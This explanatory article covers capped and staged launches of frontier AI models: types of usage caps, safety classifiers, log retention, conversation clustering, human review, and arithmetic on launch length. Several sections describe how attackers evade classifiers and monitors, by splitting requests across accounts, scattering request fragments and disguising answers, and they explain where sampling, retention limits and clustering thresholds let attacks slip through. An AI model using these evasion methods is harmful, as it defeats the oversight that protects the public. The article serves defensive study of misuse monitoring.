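# Capped launches of frontier AI models: why laboratories limit early usage, what the limits have caught and what they miss

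## What a capped launch is and why laboratories use one

A capped launch is the release of an AI model under a temporary limit on who may use it, how much, or for what. The limit is called a usage cap, and the launch window is the period from first outside access until the cap is lifted. Capped launches are a form of staged deployment, the release of a model in steps that each allow more people, more usage or more functions than the last. Software companies release updates gradually for similar reasons. AI laboratories use caps mainly for frontier models, the most capable models of their day. While a cap is in place, they can watch what people do with the model.

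Laboratories that cap a launch for safety are worried about misuse. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Attackers look for ways round both. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Prompt injection works on AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. The attacker hides instructions in a page, file or message, and the agent mistakenly follows them. An attack pattern is a method of jailbreaking or prompt injection that can be recognised across several attempts. By capping a launch for safety, a laboratory hopes to spot new attack patterns while few people can exploit them.

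### What each kind of cap limits

The simplest cap limits how many users a laboratory admits, by invitation or from a waiting list, and so limits the number of attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 is able and willing to break the model's safeguards. A launch to 1,000 people then has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a launch to a million would include ten on average. The cap only works if one person cannot open many accounts. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, suggests robust identity checks where developers restrict access.

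A laboratory can instead send the new model a share of traffic, say 5% of requests, and let an older model answer the rest. This cuts the total volume of harm roughly in proportion. It does less to limit the number of attackers, since anyone who tries often enough will reach the new model. However, an attack that needs many exchanges in a row becomes harder when the next request may go to the older model. If the laboratory assigns whole accounts rather than single requests, the cap becomes a random draw of users. The attraction of this method is that 5% of everybody's requests are much more like ordinary use than requests from hand-picked partners.

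Caps on usage per account limit how far an attacker can get with each account, because finding a jailbreak can take many attempts and a long operation such as a network intrusion takes many steps. Attackers can get around the cap by spreading the work over several accounts. The Forum warns that language models prompted to act as classifiers are prone to miss a malicious request when someone splits it into harmless-looking steps or distributes it across accounts. If a laboratory has no means of linking accounts, a per-account cap may therefore push attackers towards behaviour that is harder to detect.

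Laboratories can also switch functions off, which limits the harm each attack can do. A model that cannot run code or reach the network can still give bad advice, but someone else has to act on it. Fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data, is a good candidate to withhold because a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The drawback is that a launch cannot reveal attacks that depend on a missing function, such as hostile web pages that target a browser agent.

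### Testing, trusted access and delay

Laboratories also test models before release, and much of that testing is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail. The behaviour of users in a capped launch is informative because they have their own purposes, some of them hostile, whereas red-teamers work to a brief.

Trusted access means giving vetted people or organisations a model, or some of its functions, that the public does not get. A capped launch may begin with the same vetted people, so the two can look identical on the first day, but in a capped launch the laboratory intends to lift the limit. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes standing access controls for the most capable systems. Users would come in through hosted interfaces or access agreements, with identity checks, logging and revocation, and every use would be traceable to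 an accountable party. Because this restriction is based on what the system can do, a first month without incidents would not be a reason to lift it.

Delaying a launch gives a laboratory time for more tests or better safeguards, but it yields no evidence from use because nobody has access. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards institute, treats the options as separate. It recommends that a developer unsure about the remaining risk consider whether more safeguards are feasible, whether more time would give a more reliable estimate, or whether a more limited deployment would be appropriate.

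### The safety argument

The argument for a capped launch starts from the claim that testers cannot foresee every attack. A red team has a fixed membership and a deadline, unlike the people who attack a public model. NIST advises developers to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker, and to make the team's task easier where a gap remains. That helps with a gap in effort, but less with attacks that nobody on the team has thought of. Developers can also train a model on jailbreaks they already know, but the Forum concedes that such training "may fail to address certain novel attacks". Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) write in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that safety engineering assumes human fallibility and that no checklist of risks, including their own, is exhaustive.

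The next claim is that real use reveals some of what testing missed. This is plausible, but a cap limits how much real use can reveal. Gipiškis and colleagues expect unknown capabilities and limitations to surface particularly in "a large-scale deployment with a diverse population of users", whereas a capped launch may reach only a small group of friendly partners. The laboratory also has to look for what testing missed, and blocked requests show it only what its classifiers already recognise. To find the rest, it needs offline monitoring, which means analysing stored conversations after they took place. The Forum values this for exposing classifiers' blind spots, but it intrudes on users' privacy.

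The third premise is that the laboratory can correct or withdraw a hosted model, one that runs on servers it controls and that customers reach through a website or an API (an interface for other people's software). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy and the developer cannot recall it. Developers of open models therefore have to stage access before the full release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gradual access as a way for developers to watch for unexpected uses and refine their safeguards first, and OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example. Even for a hosted model, a fix does not undo what an attacker has already learned, and a hasty one can make the model refuse legitimate requests, such as medical questions.

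So early exposure should be small. How much this helps depends on the response lag, the time from detecting an attack pattern to having a working defence in place. As a rough model, suppose that at full launch a new attack succeeds *a* times a day, that the laboratory must see *n* successes before it recognises the pattern, and that the response lag is *L* days. Before the defence is in place, there are *n* + *aL* successful attacks in an uncapped launch and *n* + *caL* in a launch capped at a fraction *c* of full use.

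With 40 successes a day, 20 needed for recognition and a lag of 10 days, the uncapped total is 420. A cap at 10% reduces it to 60. The first 20 happen either way, and recognition takes five days with the cap instead of half a day. The entire reduction comes during the lag, so a laboratory that could patch instantly would gain nothing from the cap, and neither would one that lifted it on the fourth day, before recognition. The calculation also assumes that attackers use a jailbreak as soon as they have it, whereas a patient attacker would keep a good one until the cap was lifted.

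A capped launch can also improve safety without catching any problems, because it gives people outside the laboratory time to prepare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of company policies, quotes "Staged release to prepare the external ecosystem" as one of a developer's mitigations. If a model is good at finding software flaws, for instance, the people who maintain important software can use that time to fix them before everyone has the model.

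### Staging in industry frameworks and the EU Code

The Forum describes one possible sequence. Developers might begin with small groups of outside users or research partners under strict monitoring agreements, then move on to verified commercial customers with specific uses, then to researchers and academics with suitable credentials, and finally to the public. Each stage supplies "data about usage patterns and potential risks" for the next. A laboratory that mainly wanted to find faults might instead bring in independent researchers before paying customers.

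Company policies are briefer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the model evaluator METR, includes Microsoft's provision for phased release of models with novel or advanced capabilities. Selected groups of trusted users would get such a model first, so that Microsoft could learn how it performs in practice before opening it to everyone. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required the company to show, for sufficiently dangerous capabilities, that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability to cause catastrophe. This standard does not mention caps, but a smaller launch makes it easier to meet, because fewer people can use a jailbreak while the company fixes it.

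In the European Union, staging appears in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Signatories commit to appropriate safety mitigations, and Measure 5.1 lists staged access as one of eight examples. This can mean "limiting API access to vetted users, gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring", or holding back the weights at first. Measure 3.5 lists monitoring methods: user feedback, bug bounties (payments for reported flaws), watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use, and privacy-preserving logging. Under Measure 4.2, signatories commit to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary if the risk stops being acceptable.

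Together these measures describe the cycle that the safety argument needs, in which a provider releases a model on a small scale, gathers evidence from its use, and then decides whether to widen the release or pull back. They do not require anyone to launch in stages. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that providers may also show compliance with the EU's AI Act by other means.

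Work towards formal standards is similarly permissive. Gipiškis and colleagues list gradual access, staged release of weights and limits on the scope of deployment as separate measures, but deliberately do not say when a developer should use them. They explain, "Gradual releases provide more time to monitor for vulnerabilities and other problems." *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats gradual, gated and hosted release as strategies that may suit different levels of risk. NIST probably gives the most concise statement of a capped launch's purpose when it recommends considering deployments that provide "additional real-world evidence to inform risk assessments without presenting significant misuse risks".

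Neither the Forum's description nor Measure 5.1 specifies the size of the first stage, its minimum length, or the evidence that would justify the next one. A company could give a thousand partners access for a weekend, read none of the logs, and still call this staged deployment.

### Other reasons for a cap

Laboratories would cap many launches even without a safety reason. Running a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and a laboratory that has too few must either ration the model or let it slow down for everyone. A cap can also let the laboratory learn what heavy users cost before it sets a price, or reserve the model for its most expensive subscription. Scarcity also attracts publicity, especially when the laboratory says the model is too dangerous for general use.

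Governments may also ask for a narrower launch, or may have the power to force one. Under the timetable in the 2025 overview, the European Commission would have enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including recalls, from 2 August 2026.

Outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies, because the visible result is the same. The 50% figure in Anthropic's cap on Claude Fable 5, for example, is compatible with all of them, and several may hold at once. The company's explanation is weak evidence, since citing caution makes it look better than admitting to a shortage of chips. Silence is also weak evidence, because a laboratory that announced which attacks it was watching for would be helping the attackers. NIST recommends that developers publish details of their safeguards only as far as they can without making them ineffective. Under the EU Code, signatories describe their mitigations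 in a report to the EU's AI Office, which they may send through a secure channel instead of publishing, so the regulator may know the reason for a cap when customers do not.

Some details suggest why a laboratory has capped a launch, though none is decisive. If customers can pay to exceed the limit, or if it lifts when new data centres open, the reason is probably computing power or pricing. Vetting of users, restrictions on particular functions and a stated condition for widening access suggest a safety motive. A cap can limit harm whatever the motive. One imposed because chips are scarce still reduces the number of attacks, and the laboratory can still learn from it if someone studies the conversations.

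### When staging adds little

Some people who want strong safeguards doubt that staging matters much, because most new models improve only slightly on models already available. If last month's model was safe for everyone to use, a marginally better one hardly needs a gradual introduction. They also argue that a laboratory would already have the protection that staging offers if it measured dangerous capabilities well, left a margin for error, made its safeguards hard to break and monitored use for misuse. On this view staging is a backstop for laboratories that do those things badly. The argument still leaves room for a modest version of staging, in which a laboratory at first holds back fine-tuning and the most powerful agent tools, or gives them only to trusted users or to a group small enough to watch closely.

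The doubters' argument about small steps holds only while the steps are small, and the capability jumps of 2026 were larger. The average improvement matters less than whether a model makes some kind of misuse newly practical. OpenAI's policy, as METR excerpts it, reserves the label "Critical" for capabilities that create a qualitatively new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. Experience with earlier models is, almost by definition, a poor guide to a model with such a capability, so the doubters' own reasoning favours staging its launch. Small steps can also add up to such a capability, and a new function can open a new line of attack on a model that is no cleverer than its predecessor.

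The point about other safeguards is harder to dismiss, because a cap would add little if they all worked. But laboratories would have to know that they worked, and most of the evidence before launch comes from the same testers whose foresight is in question. NIST describes some measurement methods as relatively immature and advises developers to interpret their results accordingly. A cap is useful protection when a laboratory is overconfident in its test results. It is a poor substitute for classifiers, monitoring and people who can repair a safeguard quickly, and a laboratory short of all three would probably do better to work on them than on more elaborate launch stages.

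## How monitoring during a capped launch finds an unfamiliar attack

Suppose a customer of a newly launched model wants help breaking into a company's network and finds a way of asking that no tester tried. The laboratory has several chances to notice. A safety classifier checks the conversation in real time. The laboratory then stores a copy, and other software compares it with thousands of others. If something looks odd, an employee may read the conversation and search for other accounts doing the same. The laboratory can then ban the accounts, write a new rule or retrain the classifier. A new attack has a good chance of passing the classifier, so finding it depends mostly on the later checks.

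### The classifier during use

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail a classifier system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that scores the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds very little computation, and Anthropic can run it on every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a small language model. The system then gives the two scores roughly equal weight and refuses only if the combined score is high. Since the probe never blocks anything by itself, Anthropic can set a low threshold for sending exchanges to the second classifier.

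The company ran this system on real traffic for a month from December 2025, without letting it act on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so the false-positive rate was lower. The detection rate can't be calculated from this traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the system missed.

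Other classifiers block requests much more readily. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a wide "safety margin", deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless and sending them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also says that the classifiers on the later Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

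### Why a new attack gets through

Classifiers learn from examples. Anthropic generated artificial training examples for the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) from a "constitution" it wrote, a set of rules about harmful and acceptable content. The company could therefore prepare for a new threat by changing the rules, without waiting for real attacks. But examples generated from rules mostly cover ways of asking that somebody has already imagined.

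A new attack can also exploit the design of the system. The 2025 version had one classifier that checked the user's input and another that checked only the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues report two kinds of attack that got past them. In one, attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and had the model put them together. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer so that it made little sense without the question. More training on disguised answers might not have helped much with the second kind, because the output classifier didn't receive the question. Anthropic switched to an "exchange" classifier, which checks the answer together with the question.

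The company then paid testers to attack successive versions. It counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues reported the following results, with computation measured relative to the oldest system.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
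|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost has certainly fallen, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, testers would expect to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and if finds were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Disguising an attack can also make the model perform worse. Two disguise techniques cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of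 hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap between those two lower scores worried Anthropic because it suggests that a better disguise might reduce the model's performance less.

### Storage and the 30-day rule

If our attacker's conversation passes the classifier, the laboratory needs a stored copy to study it later. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* explains that the company normally deletes data from its API within 30 days. Some business customers had negotiated "zero data retention", under which Anthropic analysed their prompts and answers and then discarded them. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for that model and others of similar capability. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned clients that the rule overrode existing agreements and had no opt-out.

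Anthropic's reason for the rule was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Most of these, viewed individually, are just requests that the model refused. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also consist of steps that look ordinary on their own. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that the rule had "real costs for us with customers", but says that it allowed the company to research and mitigate jailbreaks.

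The 30-day retention period is harder to justify than retention itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without showing that this had to be 30 days. The period matches Anthropic's normal limit for API data, so the company may simply have extended its usual practice to everyone. If an attacker spread an operation over three months, the records of the early steps would be deleted before it ended, unless something flagged them and caused Anthropic to keep them.

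*Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of the company's June help page, includes endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. But many regulated firms could not use the model on these terms, even if they accepted the security argument. Letting Anthropic store their data meant notifying their own customers, changing contracts and meeting internal storage rules. They also objected to who might read the data. Anthropic's staff could see stored conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. But some firms are legally required to restrict who sees privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, which their own employees are already cleared to see.

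In September 2026 Anthropic offered a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

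This works well for stolen credentials, because the customer is a victim and can recognise activity that its staff did not carry out. It works less well for an unfamiliar jailbreak, because a bank's security team can decide whether an employee has misbehaved but cannot see other customers' activity and may not know that a technique is new. Anthropic's announcement leaves open whether anyone would see all ten flags if a pattern produced one at each of ten companies. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, the default retention period was still 30 days in November 2026, but eligible customers could temporarily use Fable models for internal purposes with zero retention. The classifiers still check those customers' requests, but if they miss an attack, the laboratory has no stored data in which to study it later.

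### Grouping similar conversations

With a stored copy of the conversations, the laboratory can look for attacks without knowing in advance what they look like. Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) was an early published system for this. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of summaries with similar meanings, and groups nearby embeddings into clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and description. Analysts can browse thousands of clusters on a map and colour them by size, growth or classifier score.

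In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not what share of attacks it would find. Clio cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations to run.

Laboratories can find what their classifiers miss by looking for clusters of conversations where two measures disagree. Anthropic had a Claude model rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for concern, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well across clusters, with a correlation of 0.71, but the exceptions were more useful. The classifiers flagged only 31% of one cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged CVs and the combat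 statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A missed flag did not always mean that the user got anything harmful, since the model itself might have refused. Because the second measure was another model's judgement, both measures could miss an attack that looked innocent.

Anthropic used Clio this way in October 2024, when it launched a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. The company clustered a large sample of conversations in which Claude was operating a computer, and used the results to refine its safeguards and act against accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not identify a previously unknown attack, so the case supports the method but does not show how often it succeeds.

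Clustering is harder to use in a small launch. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters with few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the threshold. With a thousand users, a new jailbreak might appear in only five conversations and be discarded under that rule. Anthropic therefore drops the threshold for safety investigations and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A cap that limits an attack to one or two conversations therefore also makes it harder to find by clustering.

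Anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour, can pick up some of these rarer cases. An account that has only drafted contracts and suddenly starts scanning networks is suspicious even if no other account does the same. During a launch, however, there is little normal behaviour to compare with. Customers try unusual things with a new model, and the laboratory has to judge them against how they used the previous model.

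### Human review and what a cap does for it

Scale matters most when people have to read the suspicious conversations. Suppose that monitoring flags 5% of sessions, close to the share that Anthropic's probe escalated. One million sessions a day would produce 50,000 flags, and 100 million would produce five million. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag can check about 100 a day, so the smaller launch would need 500 reviewers and the larger one 50,000.

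A second automated stage reduces the number of cases people must read. In Anthropic's test, the full system would have refused only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. At that rate, the smaller launch leaves about 500 cases a day, which five people could read, while the larger one still needs about 500 people. But the second stage also learned from known attacks, so an unfamiliar one may well be among the 99% of exchanges it clears. Reviewers therefore need to look at some of those too.

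If reviewers can read only a small sample of the flagged sessions, they miss most of what happens. Consider again a new attack that would succeed 40 times a day at full launch and that the laboratory recognises after seeing 20 successes. Assume that every successful attack is among the flagged sessions and that 500 reviewers read 50,000 flags a day. At full launch, with 100 million sessions, they read 1% of the flags and see a successful attack about every two and a half days. They need about 50 days to see 20, and in that time 2,000 attacks succeed. If a cap limits use to 1% of the full level, the reviewers can read every flag. They still need about 50 days to see 20 successful attacks, but those 20 are the only ones that succeed in that time.

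So in this example, the cap greatly reduces the number of attacks that succeed for each one the reviewers see, but it does not make the reviewers any faster. They could find attacks sooner by reading a few conversations from each cluster instead of choosing at random, though this helps least with attacks too rare to form a cluster.

Sampling also makes it harder to recognize an operation that runs over several sessions. If an attacker splits a job into ten sessions and reviewers see a random 1% of all sessions, the chance that they see at least two of the ten is about 0.4%. Sampling whole accounts is better because reviewers then see either all of an account's activity or none. Full review under a cap avoids the problem, provided the attacker's sessions get flagged.

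OpenAI has gone further in automating review, though the system it described in August 2026 is for its own training and test runs. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or word fragment) and pass anything concerning to a series of automated investigators that cost more to run. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the run.

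The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and it has not published detection or false-positive rates. A laboratory could hardly treat paying customers the same way, because pausing every doubtful session would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI says it can respond to customers' cyber activity by blocking an answer, sending the request to a less capable model, or escalating it for enforcement, which combines automated and human review.

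### Linking accounts

When a reviewer finds our attacker's conversation, the next step is to check whether the same person or group is using other accounts. Clio helped Anthropic find such linked accounts. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed an automated network, which Anthropic removed. In another, many accounts used an identical complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues note that simpler tools that match exact text would have missed several of these operations, because the wording varied while the meaning stayed the same.

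Accounts that send similar requests may have different owners, since people copy prompts from each other. Shared payment details would be better evidence of a common owner, as would accounts that take over from one another as each reaches its limit. Authorised staff at Anthropic investigated clusters before any accounts were banned, which protects innocent users but slows the response.

### Reports from outside

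Some attacks will leave no recognisable trace in the logs, so a laboratory depends on other people to report them. Quartz (2026) reports that a bug bounty before Fable 5's launch logged over 1,000 hours of attempts without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. After Amazon researchers reported a narrower bypass, Anthropic opened a further programme for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Unlike log analysis, a good report comes with an explanation of how the attack works, but a bounty only attracts people who are willing to share what they know.

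Reports from ordinary users have the opposite bias. People complain when a model refuses a harmless request, but rarely when it helps them do something forbidden. Their complaints still help with detection, because each false alarm the laboratory removes gives reviewers more time for real alarms.

Threat intelligence from security firms, governments and other laboratories covers what happens after the conversation. Clio could only analyse conversations, so it could not show whether anyone used an answer to break into a network. Investigators of a break-in see the damage and may find a stolen API key or a script that calls the model. The laboratory can use a date and a key to find the sessions in its logs, if it has kept them.

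### Telling a new pattern from a reworded one

A laboratory that mistakes an old attack for a new one wastes effort on a defence it already has. Mistaking a new attack for an old one is worse, because the laboratory may patch the wording and leave the method working. Clio's clusters do not reliably distinguish new attacks from old ones, because Clio groups conversations by what people ask for. It can place a new technique in an old cluster if the topic is familiar, and an old technique can look new if the topic is unusual.

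Experiments are more reliable. The laboratory can restate the attacker's request plainly. If the classifier catches the plain version but misses the original, the attacker's technique got the request through, whereas if it misses both, the classifier doesn't cover that topic. Testers can then use the same technique with a different harmful request. If it still works, the technique doesn't depend on one lucky phrase. They should also try the defences that stopped earlier attacks, and reword the new attack while keeping its structure. An attack that still works in both tests probably exploits a weakness that earlier fixes did not address, as disguised answers did with a classifier that was not given the question.

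Finding the same method in several accounts with no apparent connection is good evidence of a pattern, though it may only mean that someone has published the method. Searching older logs can show when the method first appeared, but with 30-day retention the search covers only the past 30 days. A laboratory would benefit from keeping descriptions of past attack patterns after it deletes the conversations.

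A well-known jailbreak can deserve a faster response than an ingenious new one that unlocks nothing useful. Anthropic's published draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks rates a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can obtain it. A public technique gets the highest score for availability.

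### From discovery to defence

Banning the accounts is the quickest response, but the attacker may come back under another name. Blocking a particular phrase or structure is nearly as quick, though rewording will often defeat the rule. Retraining the classifier is slower but should last longer. For the biology update to Fable 5, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, consulting internal and external experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught harmful requests. That update was meant to reduce false positives. A laboratory facing an active attack would hurry, but most of the steps would be the same.

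The classifier that Anthropic retrained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and is not an estimate of how often the classifier will block the next one. While a better classifier is in training, the laboratory can lower the threshold for blocking, which immediately stops some attacks but also some legitimate work.

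## How long a capped launch must last

A laboratory can detect an attack only after someone has tried it, and a tight cap makes attempts rare. A short launch window may therefore end before anyone has tried a serious attack. Simple arithmetic can roughly estimate how long the window should be, but the estimate can be wrong if attackers deliberately wait.

### The wait for a first detection

Suppose that at full use a model would handle *U* sessions a day, and that a fraction *p* of them would contain a successful attack of some new kind. A cap reduces use to a fraction *c* of the full level, and monitoring detects each attack with probability *d*. On average, the laboratory detects *cUpd* attacks a day. If attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that it has detected none after *t* days is *e* to the power −*cUpdt*. The mean wait for the first detection is 1/(*cUpd*)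 days, but the chance of having detected nothing takes about 3/(*cUpd*) days to fall to 5%.

As in the earlier rough model, the cap reduces only the attacks during the response lag. If monitoring detects a fraction *d* of attacks, the laboratory should expect 1/*d* attacks up to and including the first one it detects, or a little over three if *d* is 30%. Another *cUpL* attacks follow during a lag of *L* days, so the expected total is 1/*d* + *cUpL*. This assumes that the laboratory can recognise the pattern from one detection. If it needs several, the wait and the number of attacks before recognition both grow in proportion.

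The table uses invented numbers: 100 million sessions a day at full use, one attack per 10 million sessions, a 30% chance of detecting each attack, and a five-day response lag.

| Cap | Mean wait | 95% wait | Attacks up to first detection | Attacks during response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 1 day | 3.3 | 50 | 53 |
| 10% of full use | 3.3 days | 10 days | 3.3 | 5 | 8.3 |
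| 1% | 33 days | 100 days | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 333 days | 1,000 days | 3.3 | 0.05 | 3.4 |

A 1% cap reduces the total from 53 attacks to about four, but a 10% cap achieves most of that reduction. Tightening the cap from 10% to 1% prevents another 4.5 attacks but adds a month to the mean wait, and going below 1% prevents almost nothing. The two parts of the total are equal when the mean wait equals the response lag, which happens here at a cap of about 7%. Tightening the cap below that level mostly lengthens the wait.

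The table also assumes that the laboratory keeps the cap until it has found and fixed the attack. If it instead lifts the cap after a week unless it has detected the attack, a 1% cap has only a 19% chance of revealing the attack in time, and the expected total rises to about 44. With a 10% cap, the chance is 88% and the expected total is about 14. So if the window has to be short, a looser cap can protect people better. With these numbers, the best cap is about 14% for a one-week window and about 5% for a 30-day window. A real laboratory can't calculate the best cap exactly because it doesn't know *p*, but it can try a range of plausible values.

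Treating *d* as fixed is reasonable for automated monitoring. With a fixed number of human reviewers, *d* rises as the cap tightens, so a tighter cap also reduces the number of attacks before detection. With clustering, *d* may instead fall as the cap tightens.

The response lag may be much longer than five days. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes an imagined developer that plans to respond to new risks within a one-month "grace period". With a 30-day lag, there would be about 303 attacks in total without a cap and about six under a 1% cap. The developer would use the month to improve its safeguards or coordinate with others, and could restrict access if the risk stayed high. In the worst case that the paper simulates, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards and no defence is feasible, so the developer can end the lag only by restricting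 access.

### When one success is too many

1/*d* is at least one, however good the monitoring is, so a laboratory that finds attacks by reviewing past usage has to let at least one succeed. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes patching a model's defences after seeing a few examples of a jailbreak, but acknowledges that this may not be enough on its own when a single harmful output can directly cause substantial harm.

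If such an attack is rare, it is also unlikely to succeed during the launch window. Suppose an attack is 1,000 times rarer than in the table, so that at full use it would succeed about once every 100 days. Under a 1% cap for 30 days, the chance of even one success is about 0.3%. The laboratory would almost certainly see no successes during the launch, but could then expect three or four in a year at full use. The cap would have delayed the harm by a month. If one success would be intolerable, the laboratory needs safeguards that work the first time, or it should restrict the function to trusted access.

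### What a clean week shows

Suppose monitoring has found nothing by the end of the window. The rule of three, a standard statistical shortcut, helps show how reassuring that is. If an event has probability *q* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *N* trials is (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. That chance is 5% when *q* is about 3/*N*, so after *N* trials without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/*N*.

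A week at 1% of full use gives seven million sessions in the example. If the laboratory detects no attacks in that week, the upper limit is about 0.43 detectable attacks per million sessions. At full use that would be 43 a day, and since monitoring detects only 30% of attacks, the true number could be about 140 a day, 14 times the rate assumed in the table. To lower the limit on all attacks to 10 a day, the laboratory would need 100 million sessions without a detection, which would take 100 days at 1%.

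Drug regulators face the same problem when a side effect has not appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, in their guidance, regulators prefer the rule of three to rates calculated from voluntary reports, even though it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The 140 attacks a day is likewise an upper limit, not a forecast. When someone claims that no harm was seen, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

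The question about thoroughness is harder for a laboratory to answer. It could estimate *d* by having testers run attacks through ordinary accounts without warning the reviewers, but these attacks will probably be more familiar than the ones it worries about. If monitoring detects only 3% of unfamiliar attacks, the same clean week is compatible with about 1,400 such attacks a day.

Counting sessions can also exaggerate the size of the sample. If a cap admits 1,000 people, even millions of sessions from them reveal little about people who were not admitted. Even if monitoring misses nothing, a capped period with no attacks shows only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar people would attack the model in a period of the same length. A full launch to 10 million people could therefore still include up to about 30,000 attackers.

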